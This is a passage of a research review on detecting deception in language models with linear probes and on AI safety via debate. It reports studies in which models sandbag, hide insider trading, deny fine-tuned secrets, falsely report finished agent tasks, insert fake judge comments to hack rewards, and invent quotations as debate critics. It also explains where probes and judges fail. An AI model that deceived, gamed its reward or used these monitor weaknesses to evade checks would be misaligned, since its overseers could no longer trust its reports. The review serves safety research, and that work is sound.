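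Farquhar and colleagues doubt that this method will scale to models that know things people don't. They expect a real model to have far more than a handful of features that resemble truth, which counts against the reply to their theorems that a developer could check such features one by one. To predict text from the internet, a model benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs also treats a statement and its negation as opposites. Stricter logical rules would exclude the banana and shed features, but a well-informed character's beliefs could satisfy them as easily as the model's own. Labels can separate the character's beliefs from the model's where people know the answer and the character is wrong, but they don't help on questions that nobody can check.

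## Deception probes trained on honest and dishonest examples

The CCS loss cannot distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no feature. A developer who has labelled examples of honesty and dishonesty can train an ordinary classifier instead. The labels determine which end of the probe's direction means "dishonest", but the probe can still use anything else that differs between the two sets of examples.

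### From an instruction pair to an alarm

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) developed the standard recipe in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. As Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, training has three steps:

1. Take simple facts, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal. Insert each one twice as the model's answer, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
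2. Record the hidden state at one layer for every token of the answer except the last five. The cut comes before the model commits to "largest" or "smallest", so the probe cannot rely on whether the statement is true.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts from a hidden state which instruction the model received.

Developers average the probe's scores over an answer's tokens and flag the answer if the average exceeds a threshold. They usually set the threshold so that 1% of answers to ordinary requests from the Alpaca dataset would be flagged.

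Researchers evaluate probes in two main ways. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC) is the chance that a random deceptive answer scores higher than a random honest one. If two deceptive answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and three honest ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the deceptive answer scores higher in five of the six comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. The false-positive rate is the share of honest answers that the probe flags as deceptive. Even a rate of 1% means 10,000 false alarms in a million honest answers.

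The AUROC depends only on how scores compare with each other, so adding 5 to every score would not change it, but whether an alarm goes off depends on the level of the scores. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from open models. In one of its datasets, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. On Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on instruction pairs ranked these lies with an AUROC of 0.936, yet flagged none of the 139 at the Alpaca threshold. Most of the lies scored above honest answers to similar questions but below the top 1% of ordinary text.

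Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe on models that concealed insider trading, deliberately did badly on safety evaluations (sandbagging) or played characters with a reason to deceive. Natarajan and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.96 for the probe on datasets such as insider trading and sandbagging. On the role-playing dataset, the original paper reported that the probe caught 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a discrepancy in the released code. Instead of averaging the scores within each ordinary answer before setting the threshold, the code pooled individual tokens from all of those answers, which gave long answers more weight. Correcting this lowered the detection rate to 73.2%. The AUROC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, so it would not have revealed the problem.

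### How much depends on the instructions

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the instruction pair, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0%.

They then wrote pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and other pairs that worded the honest and dishonest instructions differently. Across ten test datasets, the standard pair had an average AUC of 0.689. The best single alternative, which they chose using a small set of separate examples, averaged 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 kinds for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

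| Test dataset | Standard pair | Best pair for that dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Contradicting known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The 0.108 gain is an upper limit because the researchers picked each winner after seeing its score on the same dataset, so some of the gain must be luck. Luck doesn't explain all of it, though, because when they picked the winner on half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with the 6% expected by chance. In a separate test on artificial examples of each kind of deception, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases. A developer who knows which kind of deception to look for may therefore benefit from a matching pair. The evidence is weaker for general use. When Cooney and colleagues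 tried the more varied training data on 31 models, the probes' median accuracy fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81.

Probes trained on examples from the test datasets do much better, but this doesn't prove that they detect lying. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained a logistic regression on general examples of lying and tested it on Mistral-Small's denials of hazardous knowledge. Its AUROC was 0.13, so it usually rated the honest answers as more deceptive. A probe trained on half of the denials dataset scored 0.95 on the other half. But nearly all the lies in this dataset are some version of "I do not know". Al Zami and colleagues found that checking whether the reply denied knowledge, without looking at any hidden states, gave an AUROC of 0.916 on Llama's answers.

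Natarajan and colleagues conclude that instruction-pair probes detect the intent to deceive, because changing the facts makes so little difference. But a probe that detected only the instruction would be just as insensitive to the facts. In one of their examples, a prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. The model answered a question about the 737 MAX truthfully, but the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may classify truthful answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

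### Lying, being told to lie and speaking in character

To separate these possibilities, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 answers from three models. Each model answered questions both as a normal assistant and as one of 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the model's answers as a normal assistant.

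The table below gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. In the "own prompts" column, true answers follow an assistant prompt and false ones follow a character prompt, so a probe can succeed by recognising the prompt. In the "same prompt" column, both answers follow the character prompt. The last column compares true answers that disobey an instruction with false answers that obey it. For example, if the instruction is to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, the two answers are "(13)" and "[11]".

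| What differs between the two sides in training | Own prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to be honest or dishonest, before the same true statement | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| A character's incentive to be honest or deceptive, and the reply | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The instruction and the answer, read from the model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
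| Only the answer, which repeats or contradicts information in the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Whether a stated fact is true | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Whether a stated fact is true, including cases where the prompt demands the false answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The top row is the standard recipe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Its training data pairs the same true statement with an instruction to be honest and an instruction to lie, so it contains no lies. The probe learns to tell the two instructions apart. When both test answers follow the same prompt, that difference disappears and the probe does slightly worse than chance.

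The character-based probe, also by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, is trained on replies that are actually honest or deceptive, and it works better with a shared prompt. But it may partly track the character's beliefs. In another test, the prompt described a character who privately held a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but didn't tell the model to express it. The character-based probe scored 0.640, while several other probes scored 0.99 or more.

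Keeping the prompt fixed in training removes one confound but leaves another, because in the row where only the answer differs, the dishonest answer also contradicts the information the model was given. The resulting probe does well on shared character prompts, but its score of 0.032 in the last column means it nearly always rates the obedient wrong answer as more honest than the disobedient right one.

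The bottom row shows a probe that von Klinski and colleagues designed to avoid this. They added questions whose prompts demand the wrong answer, so that lying is the obedient response. The probe's perfect score on the obedience test is therefore unsurprising. Its 0.976 on the character test is more impressive because the training data contained no characters. The probe scored at least 0.900 on the character tests for all three models, but other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the tests of obedience, character belief and answer likelihood, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

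This probe detects false statements, which is not quite the same as detecting deception. It would flag a flat-earther's speech even if the user had requested it. Von Klinski and colleagues accept this because false content can do harm whatever the model's reason for producing it. A developer looking for scheming might find such alarms a nuisance, and the probe could miss an answer that misleads using only true statements.

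### From instructed lies to spontaneous ones

Most training examples come from models that someone told to lie, whereas the lies that worry developers are ones nobody asked for. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two in Llama-3.1-70B. Some prompts told the model to be honest, to make something up or to leave something out. Others only gave it an incentive to deceive, and an AI judge labelled the replies. These are the AUROCs for telling honest replies from deceptive ones:

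| Training examples | Tested on instructed deception | Tested on spontaneous deception |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | 1.000 | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous | 0.999 | 0.981 |

Probes trained on instructed deception carried over fairly well, but those trained on spontaneous deception carried over almost perfectly, possibly because instructed examples are labelled according to the prompt, so a probe can learn to recognise the instruction, while spontaneous examples are labelled according to what the model wrote. The probes trained on instructed deception also failed to identify the type of spontaneous deception. They correctly labelled 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three labels.

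Other kinds of spontaneous lie are harder to detect. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which a model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. Probes trained on true and false statements had an AUROC of only 0.62 on these answers from Llama-3.3-70B. They scored 0.74 on the version of the model before chat training, so later training seems to have made the model represent this kind of lie less like ordinary falsehoods. A probe trained on all the kinds of lie together did well on each, so the hidden states contain a direction that detects both this kind of lie and ordinary falsehoods, but examples of one kind are not enough to find it.

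Cooney and colleagues studied lies that come from training by fine-tuning models to have a secret and deny it. One model treated its user as female, and used feminine grammar when translating the user's words into French, but claimed not to know the user's gender. The researchers kept only lies for which the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged as lies.

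For the standard instruction-pair probe, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on trained ones. If the false-positive rate was 1%, the probe caught about 5% of the trained lies, compared with 71% of the prompted ones. The AUROC fell less sharply, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the threshold was again part of the problem. Fine-tuning wasn't the only cause, since the probe's balanced accuracy was also 0.50 when a prompt told an ordinary model to keep the gender secret. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on that prompted version but had a median of 0.65 on the trained models.

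### Detecting deception without controlling it

A direction that separates honest from dishonest answers may not change the model's honesty when a developer steers with it. In Luikham's experiments, probes detected spontaneous deception much better from the tokens of the reply than from the last token of the prompt, where their AUROC was only 0.604. But steering vectors worked best when taken from that last prompt token. Subtracting the vector for instructed fabrication made 97% of a small set of fabricated answers honest, compared with 35% for random directions.

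Al Zami and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B in 27 scenarios that gave it a reason to hide an unfavourable fact. They built one vector by subtracting the average hidden state of honest role-play from that of deceptive role-play. Adding this vector lowered the average disclosure score from 0.48 to 0.20. Adding the instruction-pair probe's direction lowered the score by only 0.09, which could have been due to chance. The role-play vector also made the answers sound like the deceptive characters, so it may have worked by changing how the model spoke. Similarly, Ying and colleagues found that their general truth direction worked as a probe across many kinds of statement, but steering along it slightly reduced the model's confidence in correct answers. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth increased that confidence.

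### An AUROC of 0.979 that misses most lies

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on AI agents that carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps. In one task, an agent used up its email quota and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. An AI judge compared the agents' reports with the record of what they had done. The training examples came from the judge's labels and some artificial dialogues. The table shows how many deceptive runs by Gemini agents the probes caught at three false-positive rates.

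| Target | Deceptive runs | AUROC | Caught at 1% | Caught at 2% | Caught at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 37 | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Any deception | 39 | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

A probe can have a high AUROC and still catch few deceptive runs at a low false-positive rate. AUROC averages over all honest runs, while the threshold for a low false-positive rate depends on the few honest runs with the highest scores. Suppose there are 1,000 honest runs, of which 20 score above every deceptive run and the other 980 score below them all. The AUROC is 0.98. But a 1% false-positive rate allows only ten false alarms, so the threshold has to lie among the scores of those 20 runs, and the probe catches no deceptive runs. It would catch all of them if 20 false alarms were allowed.

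The 18.9% is seven of only 37 deceptive runs, so the exact figure is uncertain. The false-positive rates are per turn, and runs averaged 16 turns, so more than 1% of honest runs may have set off an alarm. The probe read the hidden states of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed Gemini's transcripts, so it could detect signs of a false report in the text but not anything that only Gemini's own hidden states would reveal.

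The same weakness appears when a probe is applied to the model that is lying. Al Zami and colleagues used the honest answers in each Liars' Bench dataset to set a separate threshold for that dataset, which removes the problem of scores shifting between settings. At a 1% false-positive rate, the instruction-pair probe caught an average of 32% of Llama's lies, and the best detector they tested caught 47%.

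### What a good contrast pair needs

The dishonest examples have to be real lies. For their prompted examples, Cooney and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, which is evidence that its false answers were lies rather than mistakes. Labels can be wrong even in established datasets. Cooney and colleagues also had a model check the answer key for a Liars' Bench dataset of multiple-choice questions, and it disagreed with the key in 34% of the examples labelled as lies. If the key is wrong, an answer labelled as a lie may be correct.

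Differences other than honesty should cancel out across the dataset, as answer letters do when a developer swaps them in half the pairs used for a steering vector. Half the prompts would demand a lie, so that obedience doesn't predict the label. The same approach could separate deception from falsehood. A developer would label requested fiction as honest and misleading but true statements as deceptive, so that neither truth nor playing a character predicts the label.

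To keep the wording identical, Al Zami and colleagues put the same denials of knowledge after 60 questions that Llama could answer, where they were false, and after 60 that nobody could answer, where they were true. They tested the difference between the two groups on lies and honest denials that all read "I do not know the answer." The AUROC was 0.793, above 0.733, the upper end of the range for random directions. The method also worked on Mistral, and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma, for which there were only 34 lies to test.

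Even these pairs had a confound, because answerable and unanswerable questions tend to cover different topics. A classifier given only the text of the questions told the two groups apart 95% of the time, and 86% of the time after the researchers matched the questions more closely. Before training any probe, a developer can check whether the text alone predicts the label. If it does, the probe may be picking up on differences in the text rather than deception.

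## Debate, where a judge picks the better-argued side

A deception probe searches a model's hidden states for signs of a lie. In a debate, an opposing model earns a reward for pointing the lie out. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method for training AI systems on questions that people cannot judge unaided. The game has four steps:

1. Two copies of a model read a question, and each states an answer.
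2. They take turns making short statements for their own answer or against their opponent's.
3. A judge, who can be a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and names a winner.
4. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser by the same amount, so one side's gain is the other's loss.

After training, the developer can skip the debate and ask the model for its answer. In the original game, the debaters may choose any answer, including the same one. Many experiments instead assign them opposing answers, so one of them has to argue for something false.

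### Only relative persuasiveness counts

Suppose the judge follows the Bradley–Terry formula, so a side's chance of winning depends only on how much more persuasive it is than the other. Suppose also that honest evidence adds 1 unit of persuasiveness and a polished style adds 2.

| | Honest side's score | Dishonest side's score | Difference | Honest side wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side is polished | 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
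| Only the dishonest side is polished | 1 | 2 | −1 | 27% |
| Both sides are polished | 3 | 2 | 1 | 73% |

Polish cancels out when both debaters have it, but when only one does, it confounds the comparison, and here it outweighs the evidence. The rewards also don't measure how manipulative the debaters have become, because if both added the same large amount of rhetoric, each would win as often as before. One debater also wins even when both argue for wrong answers.

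In *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, Sornwanee (2026) works out what debaters would do in front of a similar judge. Each piece of evidence for a false answer adds 1 to its score, and each piece for the true answer adds 1 + λ, where λ measures how much easier the truth is to support. With one debater on each side, the true answer therefore gains λ on the false one each round. If the judge starts out 90% sure of the false answer and λ is 0.1, the true answer needs 22 rounds to overtake it.

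Sornwanee proves that when there are two possible answers, two debaters and enough rounds, a small positive λ leads both debaters to give the true answer, even if they would slightly prefer the judge to be wrong. If λ is negative, both give the false one, even if they would slightly prefer the judge to be right. With a third debater, one side always has more speakers, so λ no longer matters and all three give whichever answer they prefer.

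### Why a lie should be harder to defend

Irving and colleagues base their case on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In their example, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who knew nothing about passports could now choose well. The debaters follow a single line of dispute instead of listing every argument for and against each place, and a debater who abandons that line loses. A liar therefore has to defend whichever point the opponent attacks, and the opponent needs to find only one flaw.

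Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. When those pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debates, two debaters who could see the whole picture each claimed a digit, one truthfully and one falsely, and took turns revealing pixels. The judge picked whichever of the two digits had the higher logit. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time, or 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to a digit and won if the judge made any mistake.

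The debaters in this game could choose which pixels to reveal but could not fake them. Many of the successful lies were claims that another digit was an 8 or a 9. Because debaters could reveal only pixels that contained ink, the honest debater could not point to a blank area where an 8 would have had a stroke. The rules of a debate can therefore favour some lies even when debaters cannot fake evidence.

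Irving and colleagues treat the central claim as something to test for each kind of question and judge. They worry, among other things, about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion already seems true. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may not be able to change the judge's mind.

### What the complexity results assume

In terms of complexity theory, the judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. With one adviser, such a judge can settle questions in the class NP, whose answers come with a proof the judge can check. Irving and colleagues prove that with two competing debaters it can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

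For example, suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. The judge asks her to split the total between the two halves of the range, and she says there are four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the second count. Alice then says there is one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob disputes the second count again. After two more rounds they reach a single number, 15, which Alice has to call prime. The judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up at each step and that 15 is not prime. A range of a million numbers would take about 20 rounds.

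The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never errs on the final check. In the example, Bob has to know exactly how many primes each range contains. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and don't expect a real model to solve everything in PSPACE. A later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), proves that the judge needs to read only a small part of the transcript, a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the question's length.

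### Obfuscated arguments

Real debaters have limited computing power, which a dishonest debater can exploit. Suppose x is a very large product of two primes. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that x is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them could take an impractically long time. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ranges and says none contains a factor. Bob knows she is wrong about at least one range, but he would have to factor x to show which.

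Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) report in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments. These arguments contradict debate's central claim, because the lie is easy to tell and hard to refute, even though both sides know it is a lie.

One remedy is to stop breaking arguments into parts. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proposes debates in which the side with the correct answer has the higher expected reward even when its computing time is limited. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out a drawback: the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can check, which for a large computer program would mean explaining every line.

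In their own protocol, Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the false one. He only estimates how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. The debate continues on that subclaim, and she earns a reward in proportion to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimates, which anchors the whole chain to something outside the debate.

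Suppose one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true but adds that exactly one must be false, so he can still give her overall claim a probability of zero. The subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's 90% is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw among ten parts again, his error in the next round is at most 0.01. Alice knows the flaw exists but can't gain from it because she can't find it.

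Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's average gains small with little more computation than she uses. But honest arguments have to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if giving every subclaim an error rate of up to ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies find it works has a ρ of 4. A proof that needs all ten of its steps has a ρ of 10, since a 10% error rate in each step could mean that one step always fails.

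The protocol guarantees an honest prover an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d sets the number of rounds. When d is 3, this minimum is 1/256 for the drug claim and 1/10,000 for the ten-step proof. Bob's estimates must be accurate enough to detect such a small payoff, and his computation grows with the inverse square of his allowed error. Other things being equal, the ten-step proof would take him about 1,500 times as much computation as the drug claim. The protocol may reject a correct argument if every way of dividing it up is unstable. An earlier version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability using conditional probabilities, and the researchers have since corrected it.

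There is little evidence on whether ordinary training finds these strategies. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on reading-comprehension questions, and both ended up using uninformative or exploitative strategies. But the starting model had only 1 billion parameters and, before training, sometimes failed even to state a valid probability, so the result is weak evidence about stronger models.

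### One adviser instead of two

Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which one model, the adviser, argues for an answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. The adviser has no opponent to cancel out its polish. Suppose the evidence adds 0.5 to the judge's log-odds of accepting a correct answer and subtracts 0.5 for a wrong one, so the two are 1 unit apart, as before. Suppose also that the adviser argues for a wrong answer half the time.

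| | Consultancy: correct answers accepted | Consultancy: wrong answers accepted | Consultancy: judge's accuracy | Debate: judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No polish | 62% | 38% | 62% | 73% |
| 2 units of polish for everyone | 92% | 82% | 55% | 73% |
| 2 units of polish for wrong answers only | 62% | 82% | 40% | 27% |

When all the arguers become more polished, debate doesn't get worse, but consultancy does, where the judge hears only one side. If only the dishonest arguers become more polished, debate does worse than consultancy, because the judge hears the polished lie alongside the less polished truth and prefers the lie.

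Experiments up to 2024 mostly fit the second row. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that judges did better with skilled human debaters than with weak AI debaters, but worse with skilled human consultants than with weak AI consultants. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the judges' mistakes in these studies came from consultants who obscured the relevant evidence.

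### Early gains depended on hidden evidence

Most of the early experiments with language used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. In 2022, debates of one or two turns did not help judges. Longer debates helped in experiments where the debaters could read and quote the passage but the judge could not see it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) extended this result to AI debaters, and making the debaters more persuasive further improved the judges' verdicts.

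The advantage shrank when the judge could also read the passage. Some of the benefit had therefore come from debaters fetching quotations, which a search tool could also do, rather than exposing bad reasoning. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) added tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge had nothing to look up. For judges weaker than the debaters, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. But when the AI could choose which answer to defend, a weak judge was less likely to reinforce a wrong choice after a debate than after consultancy.

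These tests of debate as an aid to judges used models that had not been trained to debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained a model to debate against itself. Judges' accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, even though the training used no correct answers. Training a consultant to persuade the judge brought no such gain.

### When a critic helps an AI judge

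*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) returned to the harder case, in which the judge can see everything. One model wrote a solution and argued for it, and a critic was free to agree or disagree. The judge then labelled the solution correct or incorrect. The researchers compared this setup with consultancy using macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles.

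| Debater and judge | Task | Debater's own success rate | Judge's own success rate | Change in macro-F1 with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% | 29% | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% | 13% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 74% | 65% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 68% | 59% | +1.4 |
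| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65% | 52% | −0.2 |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's points. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good at this, and once the judge had a critique to read, it checked less and instead summarised the critic's disagreement. There were only five pairings, and the failures differed from the successes in both respects, so the experiment can't show whether the critic's advantage or the judge's checking matters more. The judge's own ability at the task doesn't explain the split, since Gemini 3 Flash could solve only an eighth of the puzzles and still gained a lot.

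Where debate helped, the main effect was that judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. The share they accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected hardly changed. This is the more useful improvement for training, since accepting a wrong solution rewards the reasoning behind it. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from one independent critique. That doesn't fit the idea that debate works by narrowing a long dispute to a point the judge can check, though rebuttals might matter more during training.

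### Judges who start out wrong

Irving and colleagues worried about judges who already believe the false answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this concern with claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken view of the general topic. The debaters and consultants were copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

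| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate, with a weighted group vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

People improved after debates but not after consultancies. However, the groups were small, with 507 people across five experiments, and the debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. Carro and colleagues report that the benefit carried over to related claims the debate hadn't covered, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their own statistical test doesn't support this.

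In the two runs shown, the AI judges had no planted beliefs and started out much more accurate than the people. One improved and the other got worse, though the decline could be due to chance. In most other settings, AI judges showed no gain comparable to people's. When identical AI judges discussed a debate, those in the minority were more likely to give up a correct answer than a wrong one. In groups of different models, judges in the minority were more likely to give up a wrong answer.

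*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a study of people talking to a single AI, also gives reason to doubt that truth has an advantage. When people had little confidence in their own answer, which is when a judge most needs help, the AI was as persuasive when arguing for a falsehood as for the truth. Falsehoods did relatively worse only against people who were already confident of the truth. Confidence was also poor protection, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. These conversations had no opponent to point out flaws, so they resemble consultancy more than debate.

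### How much rhetoric shifts a verdict

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of giving only one side a stylistic edge. Two AI debaters accused different suspects in a detective story with a known culprit. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to use one of four tactics: repeating an early impression, fallacious reasoning, needless jargon or extra length. The rewritten side accused the real culprit half the time. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

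The tactics moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. Liu and colleagues fitted a logistic model of the judge like the one above. If the sides are otherwise evenly matched, a shift of 8.6 points corresponds to an edge of about 0.35 units. If the honest side's evidence is worth 1 unit, an opponent's edge of that size would cut the honest side's chance of winning from 73% to about 66%, which is a real drop but far from the reversal in the example.

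The estimate may overstate the effect of typical rhetoric, because the experiment used only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way. But the debaters weren't trained to win, and training could find tactics that work much better. None of the four tactics had a statistically significant effect on its own. The experiment also never gave both sides the same tactic, so it doesn't show whether equal rhetoric cancels out for human judges as it does in the formula.

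### Training a model to win debates

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied what happens when a strong model trains against a weak judge for a long time. Their policy was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. The task was competition mathematics. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and the researchers used the answer key only to measure progress. They compared three designs:

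- In A, Alice writes a solution and the judge decides whether it is correct.
- In AB, Bob adds a critique before the judge decides.
- In ABA, Alice also gets to reply to Bob.

The judge voted eight times on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour and Bob's was the rest, so six votes for Alice gave her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The same model played both parts.

The researchers scored the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. A judge that accepts 95% of both right and wrong solutions scores 0, even though it would agree with the answer key most of the time if most solutions were right.

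Under A, the coefficient fell steadily. Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy declined, which is called reward hacking, where a model learns to exploit mistakes in its reward. She learnt to insert fake comments attributed to the judge or Bob, and after 30% of the training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

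Under AB, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% under A and 77.3% when the answer key supplied the reward, and didn't drop afterwards. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important than the two extra points, because without an answer key a developer can't tell when to stop. But the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions, so slower training may explain some of the delay in hacking.

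The experiments with a weakened judge also compare forms of debate. The researchers turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts held up best under ABA, followed by AB and then A. Alice's accuracy with this judge under ABA nearly matched her accuracy with the normal judge under AB. The extra turn had made no difference with the normal judge.

The debaters didn't become honest. In front of the weakened judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem. Even with the normal judge, telling Bob to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because the researchers rewarded him only for votes against Alice. When they instead rewarded him for persuading the judge of the truth, he improved only slowly. The same model readily learnt to tell right solutions from wrong ones when trained as the judge, so persuading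 the judge was evidently harder than recognising a correct solution.

Bob's advantage also had to be limited by hand. In early runs, his critiques grew longer until he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. A limit of 50 to 150 words prevented this. The limit works as an anchor, capping one source of persuasiveness unrelated to correctness, but it also leaves Bob less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that without some such restriction, debate training will usually end with the critic exploiting the judge.

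Wells and colleagues (2026) saw this happen when they trained Qwen3-30B in a similar way on easier mathematics problems, as Kenton and colleagues describe. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learnt to win with spurious objections. The starting model already solved most of the problems, and when nearly all solutions are right, a critic that can win only by having them rejected has few real errors to point out.

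Solutions improved even while the judge was being misled. This can happen when training compares solutions with one another, as GRPO does. A critic that makes the judge harsher towards everything lowers the rewards of right and wrong solutions alike, and the comparison cancels the shared part of that drop. Solutions can keep improving as long as the judge still accepts right ones more often than wrong ones.

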